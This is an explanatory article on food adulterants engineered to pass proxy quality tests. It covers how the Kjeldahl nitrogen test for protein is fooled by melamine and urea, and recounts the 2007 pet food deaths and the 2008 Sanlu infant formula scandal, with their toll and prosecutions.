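# Adulterants made to pass quality tests, from melamine milk to honey syrup

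## Hidden qualities and the tests that stand in for them

In China in 2008, a supplier could water down his milk and still pass a dairy's protein test by adding melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics and resins. The milk passed even when the laboratory ran the test correctly. The test measures nitrogen to estimate protein, and melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by mass, according to *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council.

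Food fraud, also called economically motivated adulteration, is the deliberate adulteration of food for financial gain. *Economically Motivated Adulteration (EMA) of Food* (Everstine, Spink and Kennedy, 2013) treats the two terms as equivalent. US statute defines neither, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it still covers much of the practice because it counts a food as adulterated if someone has left out or removed a valuable ingredient. The US Food and Drug Administration cites this rule in *Economically Motivated Adulteration (Food Fraud)*. Nobody knows how much food fraud there is. The Grocery Manufacturers Association has estimated that it costs the world's food industry 10 to 15 billion dollars a year and affects about a tenth of all products sold. The Congressional Research Service, which reports those figures, says most incidents go undetected because they seldom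 endanger anyone and consumers often notice nothing wrong, so the estimates are partly guesses.

Before the FDA existed, sellers whitened thin milk with chalk and coloured pale cheese with red lead to make them look better to buyers. Suppliers added melamine to milk only to raise its measured protein content, as Food Quality & Safety's *The Great Melamine Scare* points out. It does nothing useful for the milk's look or taste.

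### Qualities a buyer cannot check

Buyers rely on instruments to judge qualities they cannot judge any other way. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates a distinction he drew in 1970 between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying, and experience qualities, which he cannot. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Buyers have some influence over sellers in both cases, because they can refuse to buy a dress they dislike and can switch brands if they dislike the tuna. Nelson regards the choice of whether to buy again as the main control that consumers have over experience qualities.

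*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge either before purchase or after use. Examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) include whether a farmer grew a crop organically and whether a fishing crew spared the dolphins. It makes more sense to classify attributes than whole goods, because one good can have attributes of every kind. A buyer can see the label on a tin of tuna before purchase and taste the fish afterward, but cannot tell whether the crew spared the dolphins. The classification also depends on the buyer. A household that makes its own yogurt may discover that its milk was watered when the yogurt turns out badly, but a parent who mixes infant formula from powder gets no such signal.

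Economists also use "credence good" for something whose buyer does not know what he needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys markets of this kind, where a customer can tell that his car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes fraud in such markets to the customer's lack of expertise combined with the savings from having one firm both diagnose and repair, and in its model no equilibrium is free of fraud. A milk buyer has a simpler problem. He knows he wants milk with the normal protein and only lacks a way to tell whether he got it, so someone other than the seller can check for him.

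Dulleck and colleagues ran an experimental market with 936 participants, in which sellers could supply too little, supply too much or overcharge. Letting buyers verify what they had received had at best a minor effect on efficiency. A liability rule, which required sellers to supply enough to meet the buyer's need, had a large effect. Reputation had little influence, and competition lowered prices but did not raise efficiency as long as sellers could still supply too little.

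That last result is only weak evidence against testing milk, because the experiment modelled the repair kind of market. Verification there made sellers charge the price of whatever they had supplied, but they could still supply too little. A dairy that tests milk also rejects bad batches, which is closer to liability. The experimenters could impose liability by removing the forbidden choice from the seller's options. A dairy or a court first has to find out what is in the tank, so a liability rule for a credence attribute depends on some measurement.

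Measuring protein lets the buyer judge it before he pays, much as he would judge the style of a dress. He can refuse the batch, pay according to the result, or write a minimum into the contract. Farmers with good milk gain too, since a buyer who cannot tell rich milk from thin will tend to offer one price for both.

Testing is slow and expensive. IUFoST's *Food Fraud and Adulteration* (2017), a lay account from the International Union of Food Science and Technology, notes that tests for fraud often need sophisticated equipment that can't be used in the field, and that nobody can test all the millions of litres of juice sold each year. (It also repeats a claim, which it says may be exaggerated, that a skilful adulterator could stretch one litre of milk to four and still fool the consumer.) Buyers and regulators therefore settle for a proxy test, which measures something that is easier to check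 than the quality the buyer wants (the target quality) and is normally found with it.

### From quality to verdict

In a proxy test, a laboratory measures a quantity that usually accompanies the target quality, compares the reading with a threshold, and issues a verdict. To test milk for protein, the laboratory measures nitrogen, calculates a protein figure from it, and accepts the batch only if that figure meets the required minimum.

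The honey testing that FDA (2026) describes is less mechanical, because experts make the final decision. The aim is to check that honey contains no undeclared sweetener. The agency measures carbon isotopes in the whole honey and in its protein, and compares the values with those of real honey. If they do not match, experts consider honey's natural variation and the test's margin of error before they call the sample adulterated.

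Any step in testing can go wrong. A sampler may happen to draw from the only good drum in a shipment. An instrument may be out of calibration. A regulator may set the minimum so high that some genuine milk falls below it, since milk varies with the cow, the feed and the season. A clerk may copy the wrong result onto the certificate. These are all mistakes in carrying out the process or setting the standard, and more careful work would fix them.

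A mismatch between the quality a test is meant to assess and the quantity it measures is harder to deal with. If a sample contains nitrogen that does not come from protein, even a perfect instrument will include it in the measurement, and every later step uses only the resulting number. Such mismatches can occur by accident, but they become much more likely once somebody profits from them. This is the core idea of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

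A test can err by accepting an adulterated or bad item (a false pass) or by rejecting a genuine or good one (a false alarm). Suppose a dairy tests 1,000 batches of milk, of which 900 are genuine and 100 contain added water. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the last row shows what happens if the suppliers of the 100 watered batches also use an additive that brings the reading back to the level of genuine milk.

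| Batches | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 900 genuine | 882 | 18 (false alarms) |
| 100 watered, nothing else added | 5 (false passes) | 95 |
| The same 100 watered, with the additive | 98 (false passes) | 2 |

Without the additive, the dairy accepts 887 batches, and only 5 of them, about 0.6%, contain added water. With the additive, it accepts 980 batches, and 98 of them, or 10%, contain added water, the same share as in the milk that arrived at the gate. Watered batches now fail as often as genuine ones, two in a hundred, so the result no longer helps the dairy tell which batches were watered.

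Meanwhile, the number of failures drops from 113 to 20, and an official who watched only that number would conclude that adulteration had mostly stopped. Of the 20 batches that still fail, 18 come from honest farmers.

A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because a supplier using the additive can add slightly more. The higher minimum would still make the dairy reject a few more genuine batches, and the only extra bad batches it would catch are a few that were watered without the additive.

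### What counts as an engineered adulterant

An engineered adulterant is a substance chosen or made because it satisfies a particular proxy test. One way to identify one is to ask whether anyone would still add it if buyers used a different test. Suppliers would water milk under any test they thought they could pass, since water costs almost nothing and sells at the price of milk. But they would have no reason to add melamine if dairies measured protein in a way that didn't count its nitrogen. The profit comes from the water, and the melamine hides the dilution. In honey, a single syrup can both add cheap bulk and pass the test.

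The usual lists of food fraud classify it differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Economically Motivated Adulteration* gives diluting orange juice, substituting cheaper oils and using nitrogen-containing additives as examples, and stresses that the aim is profit, not harm. Food Safety Magazine's *Public Health Implications of Economically Motivated Adulteration* separates substitution, such as cheap escolar sold as tuna, from "artificial enhancement", where an unapproved additive enhances a product's attributes, and gives melamine as the most notorious instance. That second category is broader than adulterants engineered to pass tests. Chalk in milk would fit well enough, though it wasn't added to pass a proxy test.

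An engineered adulterant differs from related kinds of failure because the laboratory does the test correctly and still reaches the wrong verdict. If the dairy kept a sealed sample of a suspect batch and a second, honest laboratory repeated the same test on it, the sample would pass again.

If a supplier simply dilutes a product and counts on nobody testing that batch, a second laboratory will find too little protein. Retesting also exposes a forged certificate or a bribed laboratory, because an honest laboratory using the same method gets a different result. An engineered adulterant, however, passes at every laboratory that uses that method. Sealed samples, surprise inspections and cross-checks between laboratories are therefore good remedies for fraud in the handling of a test, but they don't stop adulterants designed to pass it.

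Accidental contamination also differs in that nobody intends it to change a test result. Melamine that got into food from a plastic container would be a contaminant and a safety question, but the same substance is an engineered adulterant only when someone adds it to affect a test. "Engineered" therefore need not mean that a chemist designed something new, since melamine was already an ordinary industrial product.

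Three conditions have to hold before such an adulterant is worth anyone's while:

- The test responds to something besides the target quality.
- That something is cheaper to supply than the target quality.
- The seller knows, or can learn, what the buyer tests.

A little algebra shows how the first two fit together. Let *q* be the amount of the target quality in a litre and *a* the amount of additive, and suppose the reading is *q* + *ka*, where *k* is the instrument's response to a unit of additive relative to its response to a unit of the target quality. If *k* is zero, no amount of additive will raise the reading. If *k* is positive, a seller can replace one unit of the target quality with 1/*k* units of additive and keep the same reading. If a unit of the target quality costs *c* and a unit of additive costs *p*, including any risk of punishment, the swap saves money whenever *p*/*k*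 is less than *c*. The threshold does not appear in this comparison, which restates the table's point about stricter minimums.

Milk meets the first condition many times over. Taylor (2014), in *USP updates guidance on milk adulteration*, reported on draft guidance from the US Pharmacopeial Convention, a standards body, that covered 41 nitrogen-containing substances a fraudster might add to milk to raise its apparent protein content. Some, including melamine, contain so much nitrogen that they raise the reading without greatly changing the milk's appearance. Appearance matters because buyers also test milk with their own senses, and they would reject it if an additive curdled it or turned it green.

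A rule can give producers a financial motive to adulterate food. According to IRGC, Chinese regulators imposed strict nutrition requirements after an earlier scandal over infant formula with little nourishment in it. The protein needed to meet them was expensive, so producers looked for a cheaper way to appear to comply.

Griffiths, writing in *Food Technology*, attributes the melamine frauds to "knowledge of chemistry and criminal intent" and says that they exploited a weakness in the standard protein tests. Somebody must have understood the chemistry at the start, but most of those who came later probably needed to know far less, because melamine had been used for years to fake protein in animal feed, and IRGC calls the practice something of an open secret in China. A supplier who has heard that a powder raises the protein figure can use it without knowing why it works or what else it does,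 and IRGC reports that the industry widely believed melamine to be essentially non-toxic.

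## How the nitrogen test for protein works and why melamine passes it

Laboratories usually determine how much protein a food contains by breaking it down completely and measuring its nitrogen. Proteins are chains of amino acids, all of which contain nitrogen, whereas fats and carbohydrates contain none. The two main methods are one that the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas described in 1826 and one that the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl developed in 1883. AOAC International, an association that sets standards for analytical methods, lists both as standard for food protein, according to Scientific American's *Protein Pretense*.

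### Counting the nitrogen

The Kjeldahl method consists of digestion, distillation and titration. To digest milk, an analyst weighs a sample into a flask and boils it in concentrated sulfuric acid. Potassium sulfate raises the boiling point and a copper salt speeds up the reaction. According to Hanna Instruments' *Determination of Protein Content in Milk Through Total Kjeldahl Nitrogen Analysis*, milk needs about one and a half to two hours at a rolling boil. By then the acid has broken up the organic molecules and converted the protein's nitrogen into ammonium sulfate, a simple salt.

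The analyst then adds sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali, which turns the ammonium into ammonia gas. Steam carries the ammonia into a second flask, where boric acid traps it, as in the procedure for whey in BUCHI's *Nitrogen and Protein Determination in Whey Protein Concentrates and Demineralized Whey Powder*. For the titration, the analyst adds hydrochloric acid of known concentration until it has neutralised all the trapped ammonia. Each molecule of ammonia contains one nitrogen atom and reacts with one molecule of hydrochloric acid, so the volume of acid gives the amount of nitrogen. If 5 grams of milk need 18.6 millilitres of acid at 0.1 moles per litre, the flask held 1.86 millimoles of ammonia. Nitrogen weighs 14 milligrams per millimole, so the milk contained 26 milligrams of nitrogen, or 0.52% by weight.

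Laboratories also check their own work. iTeh Standards' *Milk and milk products*, a summary of the international standard for milk, lists blank tests, which measure nitrogen in the reagents, and recovery tests, which show whether the procedure finds all the nitrogen in a known compound. These checks make the nitrogen measurement more accurate, but they can't show where the nitrogen came from, because digestion has already broken down the compounds that contained it.

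In the Dumas method, an automated instrument burns the sample in oxygen at 800–900 °C, removes the carbon dioxide and water, and measures the nitrogen gas by how well it conducts heat. Kjeldahl's original procedure misses nitrate. AACC International's *Crude Protein* sets out a modified version, which cereal chemists approved in 1961 for feeds that contain nitrate. The modified version measures total nitrogen more accurately, but nitrate is not protein, so counting it makes the protein estimate, if anything, less accurate.

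### From nitrogen to protein

One multiplication turns the nitrogen into a protein figure:

crude protein = total nitrogen × conversion factor

The factor is the inverse of the share of nitrogen in protein. If protein is 16% nitrogen, each gram of nitrogen corresponds to 1/0.16 = 6.25 grams of protein, so 6.25 is the general factor. Milk protein contains slightly less nitrogen, about 15.7%, so dairy laboratories use 6.38. The milk in the example, with 0.52% nitrogen, therefore contains 3.3% crude protein.

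Chemists can calculate a food's nitrogen conversion factor from the known amino acid sequences of its proteins, or they can purify the protein and measure its nitrogen, according to the International Dairy Federation's *Evaluation of nitrogen conversion factors for dairy and soy* (2016). The factor depends partly on whether they count the phosphate and sugar groups attached to some milk proteins as part of the protein. These groups add weight but little or no nitrogen. One calculation that the federation reviews gives 6.32 for milk protein with these groups and 6.19 without them.

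The federation concludes that 6.25 is the wrong factor for both milk and soy, and supports 6.38 for milk and 5.71 for soy. It has an interest in that conclusion, since the higher milk factor adds 2% to a dairy product's protein figure and the lower soy factor takes almost 9% off a competing soy product's. Its evidence looks stronger for soy, where most studies fall between 5.6 and 5.8, than for milk, where several published values are well below 6.38.

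Regulators have not agreed on one factor for converting nitrogen to protein. Codex Alimentarius, the UN programme for food standards, uses 6.38 for milk-based infant formula. *Safety of frozen, dried and powder forms of house crickets* explains that EU labelling law defines protein as Kjeldahl nitrogen times 6.25. WHO, the UN's health agency, and the Food and Agriculture Organization convened experts on the factors for infant formula as recently as July 2019. For milk, the disputed factors differ by only a few percent, and melamine raises the protein reading whichever one is used.

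Total nitrogen also includes nitrogen from compounds other than protein. *Protein Determination* lists nitrate, ammonia, urea, nucleic acids and free amino acids among these sources in food. Such compounds contain about 6% of the nitrogen in milk, so the example milk has 3.3% crude protein but only about 3.1% true protein.

To separate protein nitrogen from other nitrogen, an analyst can add trichloroacetic acid, which makes the protein clump together, and then run a Kjeldahl test on the remaining liquid. *Feasibility of using nitrogen distribution of milk* uses this procedure. Subtracting the nitrogen in the liquid from the total leaves the nitrogen in protein, but each sample needs two digestions instead of one.

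### Why the shortcut works on honest milk

A buyer of genuine milk loses little by treating all its nitrogen as protein, because the error is small and fairly steady. Urea accounts for about 55% of milk's non-protein nitrogen, and its concentration is usually between 180 and 400 parts per million, according to *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* (Hilding-Ohlsson, Fauerbach and colleagues, 2012). A rise from the bottom to the top of that range changes the crude protein figure by less than 0.07 grams per 100 grams of milk, or about 2% of the reading. A dairy can allow for a steady 6% excess when it sets its minimum or its price, and a batch with clearly more crude protein will also have more true protein.

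The assumption fits some other unadulterated foods badly. *Nitrogen-to-Protein Conversion Factors for Edible Insects on the Swiss Market* found that a factor of 6.25 overstates the protein in mealworms, crickets and locusts by 17% on average. Chitin, the nitrogen-containing material in insect shells, explained only about a quarter of the error. Because the three species gave similar results, a lower factor of 5.33 corrects most of it. No factor can correct for melamine, because suppliers add different amounts.

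Kjeldahl's method became standard because it is reliable and works on many foods. Julian McClements, a food scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Scientific American that it "proved to be a robust, precise method". Alternatives such as chromatography cost more and take longer, partly because the analyst must first extract the protein by a method that differs from food to food.

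Laboratories can measure the amino acids directly instead, but this has its own problems. *Evolution and significance of amino acid scores for protein quality* explains that the acid used to split the protein apart destroys some of the amino acids, and that results differ between laboratories. The review accepts that multiplying nitrogen by 6.25 overstates the protein in almost every source, but still finds that using nitrogen with conversion factors makes studies easier to compare than adding up amino acids does.

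Using the conversion factor 6.25 throws off energy calculations by no more than about 1% in most diets, according to an estimate quoted in Hill Laboratories' *Nitrogen Testing and Protein Factors*. The guidance recommends measuring protein only by amino acid analysis in foods that are someone's sole source of nourishment, such as infant formula.

Wheat gluten and rice protein concentrates sell for more when they contain more protein, so a seller can profit by artificially raising the nitrogen reading. Buyers who pay by protein content need a test that is cheap enough to run often and repeatable enough to settle disputes with sellers. Measuring nitrogen meets both needs as long as nobody tampers with the product's nitrogen content.

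ISO, the international standards body, reviewed its Kjeldahl standard for milk, *Milk and milk products* (2014), in 2022 and kept it in force. The standard covers liquid milk, cheese and dried products, including infant formula. BSI's *Milk and milk products*, the British edition, notes in its scope that crude protein results will be inaccurate if a product contains nitrogen from non-milk sources. It also excludes samples containing ammonium caseinate, presumably because the nitrogen in the ammonium would count as protein. But a laboratory cannot tell from a Kjeldahl reading whether a sample contains nitrogen from non-milk sources.

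### What melamine adds to the reading

Melamine (C₃H₆N₆) has a molecular weight of 126.1, of which its six nitrogen atoms account for 84.0. Nitrogen therefore makes up 66.6% of its mass, more than four times the share in milk protein.

One gram of melamine contains 0.666 grams of nitrogen. Multiplying this by 6.38 gives a reading of about 4.2 grams of crude protein, and the general factor of 6.25 gives almost the same result. In the formula for the reading, *q* + *ka*, melamine's *k* is about 4.2. A supplier could have paid four times as much per gram for melamine as for milk protein, counting the risk of punishment as part of the price, and still have saved money.

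An analyst cannot tell melamine from protein during the test because digestion turns the nitrogen from both into ammonium sulfate, and combustion turns it into nitrogen gas. *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening* (Pintilii, Mihaly Cozmuta and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on brown rice flour mixed with melamine. At the highest melamine level tested, the mixture looked the same as ordinary flour and contained no extra protein, but its apparent protein content nearly doubled, from 8.33% to 15.94%.

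### The share of melamine in a tin of formula

Infant formula from the Sanlu Group, the company at the centre of the 2008 milk scandal, shows how much melamine could contribute to a protein reading. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a review by WHO staff, gives two maximum melamine levels for Sanlu products. One is a reported 2,563 milligrams per kilogram, and the other is 4,700, from a study of 40 powders collected in children's homes, where the median was 1,900.

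Wu, Zhao and Li (2009), in *A Survey on Occurrence of Melamine and Its Analogues*, also found a maximum of 4,700 in 111 Sanlu samples, with a median of 1,000. Some of their samples came from the families of affected infants. The two studies may therefore overlap, so the matching maximum may not be independent confirmation.

At 4,700 milligrams of melamine per kilogram, 100 grams of powder contain 0.47 grams of melamine, of which 0.313 grams is nitrogen. A laboratory that multiplies nitrogen by 6.38 would report this as 2.0 grams of protein. The share of the stated protein that comes from melamine depends on the label. The last column below assumes that the label lists 15 grams of protein per 100 grams of powder and that the crude protein reading matches it.

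| Sanlu formula | Melamine, mg/kg | Crude protein from melamine, g per 100 g | Share of 15 g stated protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 111 samples | 1,000 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Median of 40 powders from homes | 1,900 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Reported maximum | 2,563 | 1.1 | 7% |
| Highest level in either study | 4,700 | 2.0 | 13% |

Neutralising the ammonia from one gram of the worst powder would take about 16.8 millilitres of the same acid, including about 2.2 millilitres for the ammonia from melamine. The analyst measures only the total, which is the amount a powder with 15% protein would need.

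A tin of formula blends milk from many suppliers with other ingredients, and Wu and colleagues detected no melamine in 24 of their 111 samples. Some of the milk in the worst tins was therefore probably much more heavily adulterated than the finished powder, which may explain why even the highest share seems modest for such a large fraud.

Measuring non-protein nitrogen separately would have shown that the worst powder was abnormal. If 6% of the nitrogen from its milk was non-protein, as in ordinary milk, adding the melamine would have raised the non-protein share of all the nitrogen to more than 18%. The crude protein figure doesn't show that change because it combines protein and non-protein nitrogen.

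### Urea, which milk already contains

Fraudsters have also used urea, CO(NH₂)₂, to raise the protein reading of milk. Nitrogen makes up 28.0 of urea's molecular weight of 60.1, or 46.6%. One gram of urea reads as about 3.0 grams of crude protein, less than the same amount of melamine.

The bigger difference for the tester is that milk naturally contains urea. Detecting it doesn't prove that someone added it, so a laboratory has to decide how much is too much. Hilding-Ohlsson and colleagues give 700 parts per million as the usual cut-off. At that limit, urea adds about 0.2 grams per 100 grams of milk to the crude protein reading, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 grams at natural levels. Enforcing the limit therefore leaves little to gain from adding urea, although a cheat could still add some to milk that is naturally low in it without exceeding the limit.

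Melamine levels are much less ambiguous. Small amounts reach food from packaging, pesticides and fertiliser, but Gossner and colleagues expect these to stay below 1 milligram per kilogram. The median Sanlu sample contained a thousand times as much. A laboratory could have clearly detected the adulteration in such a powder, but only by running a separate test for melamine.

### Why more honest samples would not have helped

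Chemists worked out the relation between nitrogen and protein from genuine food. Because of how cows make milk, the nitrogen in genuine milk varies mostly with the protein. This relation no longer holds once a supplier can set the nitrogen level himself.

A dairy could test ten thousand batches of genuine milk and find an almost perfect correlation between nitrogen and protein. Testing ten thousand more would make its conversion factor for genuine milk more precise, but the dairy would learn nothing about milk that someone had altered to get a good reading.

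## The pet food deaths of 2007 and the milk scandal of 2008

A year and a half before the milk scandal, melamine killed cats and dogs across North America. Between November 2006 and February 2007, ChemNutra, a Las Vegas importer, brought more than 800 tonnes of what it sold as wheat gluten into the United States from China. Gluten is the protein left after the starch is washed out of wheat flour, and pet food manufacturers use it to thicken gravy. The product was described as at least 75% protein, according to the US Department of Justice's *Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food* (2009). Invoices for at least 13 shipments totalled nearly $850,000, a little over $1,000 a tonne.

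### Wheat flour sold as gluten

The bags actually contained wheat flour and melamine, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's news report *Judge sentences importers of melamine-contaminated ingredients* (2010). Flour is mostly starch, so it could not have tested at 75% protein without the melamine.

Several companies stood between ChemNutra and whoever mixed the powder. According to FDA (2008), ChemNutra had a contract with an export broker, which had a contract with a supplier, Xuzhou Anying. A grand jury indicted all three, and prosecutors alleged that Xuzhou Anying added the melamine. But in an import alert first issued in April 2007, FDA (2009) said there was strong evidence that Xuzhou Anying was not the manufacturer. The Chinese inspection agency had told the Americans that the company bought its gluten from 25 others.

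Each shipment came with a certificate of analysis giving the supplier's own test results. ChemNutra (2007) complained in its recall notice that these certificates had not reported any melamine. But a certificate covers only the tests a laboratory has run, and a laboratory checking gluten for protein had no reason to look for melamine. Chinese inspectors did not examine the gluten either. According to the indictment, as reported by CBS News, the exporter declared the goods in a way that avoided a mandatory inspection.

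Menu Foods, a Canadian company that made pet food for many brands, told the FDA about sick and dead animals on 15 March 2007 and began a recall the next day. FDA chemists first tested for the usual causes of sudden kidney failure, including antifreeze, vitamin D, toxic metals and mould toxins, and found none. A New York State laboratory reported finding a rat poison, but the FDA could not confirm it. The agency's forensic laboratory then found melamine in both the food and the gluten used to make it, and the FDA announced the result on 30 March.

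The United States had no national system for tracking pet deaths, and nobody knows how many animals died. The FDA had confirmed only 16 deaths by mid-April, but by the end of that month owners had reported about 1,950 dead cats and 2,200 dead dogs. *Evaluation of a novel syndromic surveillance system* puts the recall at more than 54 million cans and pouches and reports a survey of veterinarians and laboratories that counted 424 affected animals. Owners' reports probably include animals that died of something else, while the confirmed figures leave out animals that nobody examined.

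By then, evidence of contamination extended well beyond one supplier. FDA laboratories had also found melamine or related compounds in 27 of about 85 samples of rice protein concentrate and products made with it, and South African manufacturers had recalled pet food containing tainted corn gluten. *Filler in Animal Feed Is Open Secret in China* (Barboza and Barrionuevo, 2007) reported that traders and farm workers in China spoke openly to reporters about melamine in animal feed.

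The FDA responded by holding every shipment of vegetable protein from China at the border until an independent laboratory showed that it contained no melamine or cyanuric acid, a related chemical. The order covered wheat, rice, corn, soy and mung beans, but not milk. China was reportedly banning melamine in food for export and for sale at home. But Chinese newspapers still described its use in feed as common after the milk scandal, according to Dialogue Earth's *Melamine in feed is an “open secret”*. Dairies also measured protein by its nitrogen, so the 2007 case gave them good reason to check their milk for melamine.

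ChemNutra and its two owners pleaded guilty in June 2009 to selling adulterated and misbranded food. The judge fined each owner $5,000 and the company $25,000, a total of about 4% of the shipments' value. He ordered no further restitution because companies in the supply chain had already agreed to a $24 million settlement with pet owners.

### Who added melamine to the milk

Much of China's milk came from small farms and passed through collecting stations before it reached a dairy. Some dairies had set up their own farms, but others, including Sanlu, depended on independent stations. *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (Zhao and Lim, 2008), a briefing written three weeks after the news broke, reports that neither the dairies nor the state supervised these stations. China's agriculture minister explained that the stations were too new to have any regulations.

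A station owner could sell his milk only if it passed the dairy's protein test. He could gain from adding water as long as the dairy still accepted the milk. Gossner and colleagues place the adulteration at this stage, with melamine going into raw milk that someone had already diluted. Zhao and Lim write that station owners may also have colluded with farmers or with the dairies' purchasing agents. The dairy had little reason to question a good reading, since it needed enough protein in its own formula.

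Milk from farmers and small traders could also fail the test. Police arrested two brothers who had supplied a station linked with Sanlu. Buyers had refused their milk because it contained too little protein, and the brothers later learned that melamine would raise the reading. Zhao and Lim don't say whether the brothers had watered the refused milk. If they hadn't, buyers had rejected genuine milk because of the test, which gave the brothers a reason to cheat.

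The additive had its own suppliers, who sold it as "protein essence". Wu and colleagues analysed 56 unlabelled samples of adulterants used at collecting stations and found high concentrations of melamine in 31. The 15 for which they give detailed figures averaged 18% melamine. In a nitrogen test, the melamine alone would make such a powder look about three-quarters protein, so a buyer who had it tested would have found the name plausible. The other 25 samples may have served another purpose, such as thickening thin milk.

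According to ChinaFile's *Food in China*, Wang Shiping, a food scientist at China Agricultural University, argued that neither farmers nor ordinary technicians could have come up with the scheme, because it required knowledge of the Kjeldahl method and the chemistry of additives. He is probably right that inventing it took expertise, but station owners could buy the powder ready-made.

### Nine months from the first complaints to the recall

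Parents began complaining to Sanlu in December 2007 that babies who drank its formula were ill and had discoloured urine. In the spring of 2008, paediatricians in Gansu, Hebei, Beijing and elsewhere noticed an increase in kidney stones, which are normally rare in infants. The first known death came on 1 May. Sanlu found melamine in its products in June, according to information Chinese authorities later gave to an international network of food safety agencies, but did not tell the local government until August.

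Sanlu's board discussed the contamination on 2 August. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that owned 43% of Sanlu, learned of it at the meeting and pressed for a recall, but local officials blocked it, according to Zhao and Lim. The city government of Shijiazhuang, where Sanlu had its headquarters, also learned of the contamination that day but told neither the public nor the provincial government. The Beijing Olympics opened six days later. Fonterra did not tell the New Zealand government until 5 September, and New Zealand then alerted the Chinese government.

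The story became public within days:

- On 8 September a newspaper in Gansu reported that 14 babies had kidney stones after drinking one brand of formula, which it did not name.
- On 9 September the city government reported to the province, which told the central government the next day.
- On 11 September officials named Sanlu.

The company recalled about 9,000 tonnes of powder, and the authorities seized another 2,000 tonnes from one of its warehouses.

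China's inspection agency then tested infant formula for melamine across the country. Of 491 lots dating from before 14 September, 69 contained it, and they came from 22 of 109 producers. Sanlu's contamination was far worse than the rest. The highest levels reported for the 22 companies, which Gossner and colleagues collected, show how uneven the problem was:

| Melamine in the formula, mg/kg | Companies |
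|---|---|
| More than 1,000 (Sanlu) | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 to 100 | 13 |
| 1 to 10 | 3 |
| Less than 1 | 2 |

The last two companies may have done nothing wrong, because such small amounts can be accidental. Some of the others may have bought a little adulterated milk without knowing it. Wu and colleagues found an average of 4 milligrams of melamine per kilogram in brands other than Sanlu from shops in Gansu, and 1,674 in Sanlu samples from the same province.

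The agency had also exempted Sanlu from routine inspection, as it did other producers with nationally recognised brands. Inspectors who merely repeated the protein test would not have caught the fraud. In both 2007 and 2008, people looked for melamine only after animals or children fell ill. An additive that raised protein readings as effectively but did no harm could have gone unnoticed for much longer, as melamine did in Chinese animal feed.

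### How many children fell ill

| Figures as of | Children ill | Treated in hospital | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2008 | 432 | not given | 1 |
| End of September 2008 | more than 53,000 | not given | 4 |
| 1 December 2008 | 294,000 | 51,900 | 6 |

The first and last rows are official Chinese figures reported by Gossner and colleagues, and the middle row comes from Zhao and Lim. Much of the rise occurred because doctors were looking for cases. By December, they had screened 22.4 million children and found that about 1.3% were affected. The often-quoted figure of 300,000 is the number of affected children, rounded up.

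Counts also depend on which children doctors examine and what they accept as a case. In one group of 2,085 children, 17% had stones, but only a quarter of those had symptoms. In another group of 589, 8.5% had stones and a further 19% had suspected ones. These rates are much higher than the national figure, presumably because the children studied had drunk more of the contaminated formula. A count based on visibly ill children would have missed most of those with stones, and screening missed stones too small for standard methods to detect.

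Gossner and colleagues therefore think the official total is too low. The count of six deaths is also a minimum, because it includes only children whose deaths the health ministry had confirmed were connected with the milk. In 2009, no one knew how the survivors' kidneys would fare in later life.

### How the crystals form

Melamine is not very poisonous by itself. The dose that kills half the rats or mice in a test is more than 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the body excretes half of the melamine it absorbs, unchanged, in about three hours. The harm begins in the kidneys, which concentrate melamine in the urine as they remove it from the blood.

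The tainted gluten contained both melamine and cyanuric acid, a chemical that swimming pool owners use to make chlorine last longer. Commercial melamine can contain cyanuric acid as an impurity. In the pets, the two chemicals combined into a compound that hardly dissolves in water. Its crystals form in the tubules, the tiny tubes in which the kidney makes urine, and block them. Urine can no longer drain, the surrounding tissue is damaged, and the kidneys may fail.

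Feeding experiments showed that the combination of melamine and cyanuric acid was responsible. Cats that ate food with either chemical alone stayed well, but those that ate both developed crystals and extensive kidney damage within 12 hours, according to UC Davis' *Study Identifies Deadly Chemical Duo in Contaminated Pet Food*. The cat experiment was only a pilot study, but Dobson, Motlagh and colleagues (2008), in *Identification and Characterization of Toxicity of Contaminants in Pet Food*, found the same kind of damage in rats given the mixture. They also identified individual crystals from cat and rat kidneys as melamine and cyanuric acid. Crystals from the contaminated gluten gave similar results.

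The infants' stones were different, consisting mainly of melamine and uric acid, a normal waste product in urine. Sanlu's formula contained only about a thousandth as much cyanuric acid as melamine. IRGC explains that infants have more uric acid than adults, and many live almost entirely on formula.

Gossner and colleagues estimate that an infant fed the worst brand, at its median melamine level, swallowed between 8.6 and 23.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, about 40 to 120 times the amount that WHO experts considered tolerable. Crystals form only when the melamine in urine is concentrated enough, but nobody has established the threshold. Children were more likely to develop stones if they drank formula for longer, if their formula contained more melamine, or if they drank little water. In one group of 25 children with stones, half had been drinking contaminated formula for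 eight months or more.

These findings help explain why producers could believe that melamine was harmless. Most earlier safety studies had tested it alone and in adult animals. In April 2007 the FDA was unsure whether melamine had caused the pet deaths, because the levels it had found were below those known to harm rodents.

### Trials, and tainted milk again

By the end of September 2008, police had arrested 18 people and detained 28 more. Sanlu went bankrupt that December. In January 2009 a court in Shijiazhuang sentenced two men to death, Zhang Yujun for making and selling the melamine powder and Geng Jinping for selling adulterated milk to dairies. Both were executed that November. Sanlu's chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, received a life sentence, and other company executives went to prison.

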